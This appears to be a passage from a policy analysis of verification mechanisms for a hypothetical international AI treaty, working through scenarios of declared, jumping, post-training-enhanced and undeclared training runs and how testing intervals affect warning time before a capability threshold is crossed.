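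The deadline for answers comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which gives a member 10 days to answer another's doubts and explain how the answer resolves them. The nuclear protocol allowed 30 days. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, shortens the limit to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and suggests that even that may be too long.

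State A sends its messages directly to state B, whereas *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes sending them to a joint body.

### A run that goes as forecast

The developer starts a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March and finishes it 90 days later, on 30 May. This length is realistic, since Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. The run needs about 160,000 chips at the chip speed assumed in earlier examples.

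The model scores 5 hours on 31 March, 12 on 30 April and 25 on 30 May. For simplicity, each test in the example takes less than a day.

| When | What state B knows | What it can ask | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | The number of runs planned in each band | How firm the plans are | The companies and sites involved |
| 30 January | A run in the lower band will start on 1 March and last about 90 days | How the developer estimated the compute | The training method and the model's expected abilities |
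| 2 April, 2 May and 1 June | No result notice has arrived | Whether the test took place, and under what conditions | The score |

When no notice arrives by 2 April, state B cannot tell whether the score was low, the test was late or state A is hiding the result. If state B asks that day, it should have an answer by 12 April. A reply that the developer tested the model on 31 March and found less than 40 hours would be a kind of nil return. State B could later compare that reply with the released model.

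### A jump between two tests

Now suppose the model scores 15 hours on 31 March and 180 hours on 30 April. It passed both the lower tier and the capability threshold between the two tests, so the first result notice reports a crossing that has already happened.

| When | What state B knows | What it can ask | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | The start date, length and band of the run | How the developer estimated the compute | Whether the developer expects a jump |
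| 2 April | No result notice has arrived | Whether the test took place | The score of 15 hours |
| 2 May | The model has passed the capability threshold | How the developer is containing it and who can use it | The date of the crossing |
| 12 May | The answers to questions sent on 2 May | Further details of the test | What caused the jump |

Even the developer knows only that the crossing took place in April. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Here, state B learns of the crossing after it happens but still benefits, because the run has four weeks left and the developer may not release the model for some time after that. State B may therefore have time to strengthen its networks before anyone outside the company can use the model.

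The results of a regular test can become outdated before the next model appears, because a later version of the same model can do much better than an earlier one. AISI tested two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic. The newer version completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and AISI does not say how much training separated the two versions.

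### A finished model with more computation or better tools

The model from the first case scored 25 hours on 30 May. In September its developer lets it work longer on each problem. This does not start a training run, so neither the forecast nor the 30-day notice applies. The regular tests have also ended.

Developers measure this kind of computation in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' estimated task length from about 2 hours to 14. If the example model improved by the same factor of seven, its task length would rise from 25 hours to 175, above the capability threshold.

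AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special technical skill. A new harness, the software around the model, might also help. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) investigates whether a stronger model can build a harness that improves a weaker one without retraining it.

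| When | What state B knows | What it can ask | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | No notice followed the final test | How many tokens the test allowed and which tools the model had | What the model could do with more |
| September | Nothing new from state A | Whether the developer has repeated the test | Use of the model inside the company |
| After release | What its own testers can make the model do | Why their results differ from earlier answers | Tools that the developer has not released |

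If the developer repeats the test and gets 175 hours, state A has 48 hours to report the result. But the rules do not require the developer to repeat the test, so it could use the stronger system for months without state A having to give notice.

The final test could cover several token limits to show whether the score was still rising at the highest one. AISI treats a score that is still rising as a lower bound. The rules could also require a new test before the developer adds major tools or raises the token limit sharply. The 1990 protocol offers a partial precedent (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy). If a state planned a large nuclear test with an unusual layout, the other side could require a test with a standard layout for comparison. State B could ask for scores on the same tasks with the old and new tools.

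These changes would extend the agreement well beyond training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large initial training runs but acknowledges that governments may later have to cover further training and the use of finished models.

### A run that nobody declares

In the last case, state A leaves a run out of its forecast and sends no notice before or during it.

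| When | What state B knows | What it can ask | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | A forecast that omits the run | How officials compiled the forecast | The planned run |
| During the run | Nothing, unless other evidence suggests large-scale computing that the declared runs do not explain | What the computing was for | The model and its test results |
| Afterwards | Whatever a release, a defector or an intelligence service reveals | When the developer trained the model, and why no notice came | Whether other undeclared runs exist |

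State B's right to ask questions is of little use until it has a reason to ask. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the search for evidence into two tasks: accounting for all large-scale use of declared computing clusters, and checking that no large undeclared clusters exist. Complete records from every declared data centre would accomplish the first task but would not rule out large undeclared clusters.

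Once state B has evidence, it can point to the false forecast and ask for an explanation. But if the answer is unconvincing, the example procedure has no next step. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask the organisation's executive council to obtain a further explanation, and can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors may arrive 12 hours after the inspected state hears of the request, and the council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Without any such procedure in an AI agreement, state B would have to decide alone whether to make its suspicion public or stop sending its own notices.

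### What works without inspection

The forecast, the notice before a run and the answers to questions can all work without inspectors. They let an honest government explain its plans, and they create a record of what a dishonest one claimed. Satellite images and electricity use can also help state B judge whether a site could hold 160,000 chips.

Checking the test results depends much more on independent evidence. State B cannot tell whether the developer used the agreed test, gave the model enough opportunity to perform well or reported the true score. It also cannot tell whether the 48-hour deadline was met, because only state A and the developer know when the result came in. Sealing the report would only prevent later changes to it. To check a score before release, state B would need its own testers, or others it trusted, to have access to the model.

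A lower tier therefore works best between governments that already have some way to check results. Without a way to check, it still helps an honest government warn its rival early, but a dishonest one can report nothing until the model is ready.

### How the testing interval changes the warning

For a truthful state A, the length of the warning depends mainly on how fast the model improves and how often the developer tests it. Let D be the number of days the model takes to improve from 40 hours to 160, and E the number of days between tests. State A uses the full two days to send its notice, so

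longest warning = D − 2

shortest warning = D − E − 2

The warning is longest if the model reaches 40 hours on the day of a test, and shortest if it does so just after one. If the shortest warning is zero or less, the notice may arrive after the crossing.

Improving from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings, or about 286 days at AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. But AISI's rate describes the best models available over time, and a single model may improve much faster during training. The table therefore also includes an invented model that takes 40 days and the model from the second case, which takes about 17 days if it improves at a steady rate throughout April.

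| Days between tests | Shortest warning if D = 286 | Shortest warning if D = 40 | Shortest warning if D = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 274 days | 28 days | 5 days |
| 30 | 254 days | 8 days | None |
| 60 | 224 days | None | None |

The testing interval hardly matters when improvement is slow, but for the model that takes 40 days, testing every 10 days instead of every 30 raises the shortest warning from 8 days to 28. With tests every 60 days, the notice would arrive too late about 37% of the time, assuming the model is equally likely to reach 40 hours on any day between tests.

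Testing every 10 days would also have given some warning in the second case. The model would have scored about 79 hours on 20 April, and state B would have heard by 22 April, almost a week before the model crossed the threshold.

The slow column may be too optimistic. AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same adjustment applied to the 4.7-month figure, 286 days would shrink to about 180.

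With more frequent testing, a 90-day run would need nine tests instead of three, and if each took several days, the developer would spend much of the run testing. Longer runs would need even more tests, and Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the agreement instead required three evenly spaced tests per run, the tests in a nine-month run would be about 90 days apart.

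Lowering the reporting tier would also give more time. With a tier of 20 hours, the 40-day model would need one more doubling between the tier and the threshold, which would add about 20 days. Tests every 30 days would then give at least 28 days' warning, the same as tests every 10 days with the original tier. But the run in the first case, which ended at 25 hours, would also trigger a notice, although its model was still far from the threshold.

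Sending notices faster helps much less, because a 24-hour deadline would add only one day. The deadline for answers could matter more once state B has received a notice. With tests every 30 days, the 40-day model might cross the threshold eight days after the notice, while state A could lawfully wait ten days to answer a question about it. If answers were due within five days, state B would have one at least three days before the crossing, provided it asked as soon as the notice arrived.
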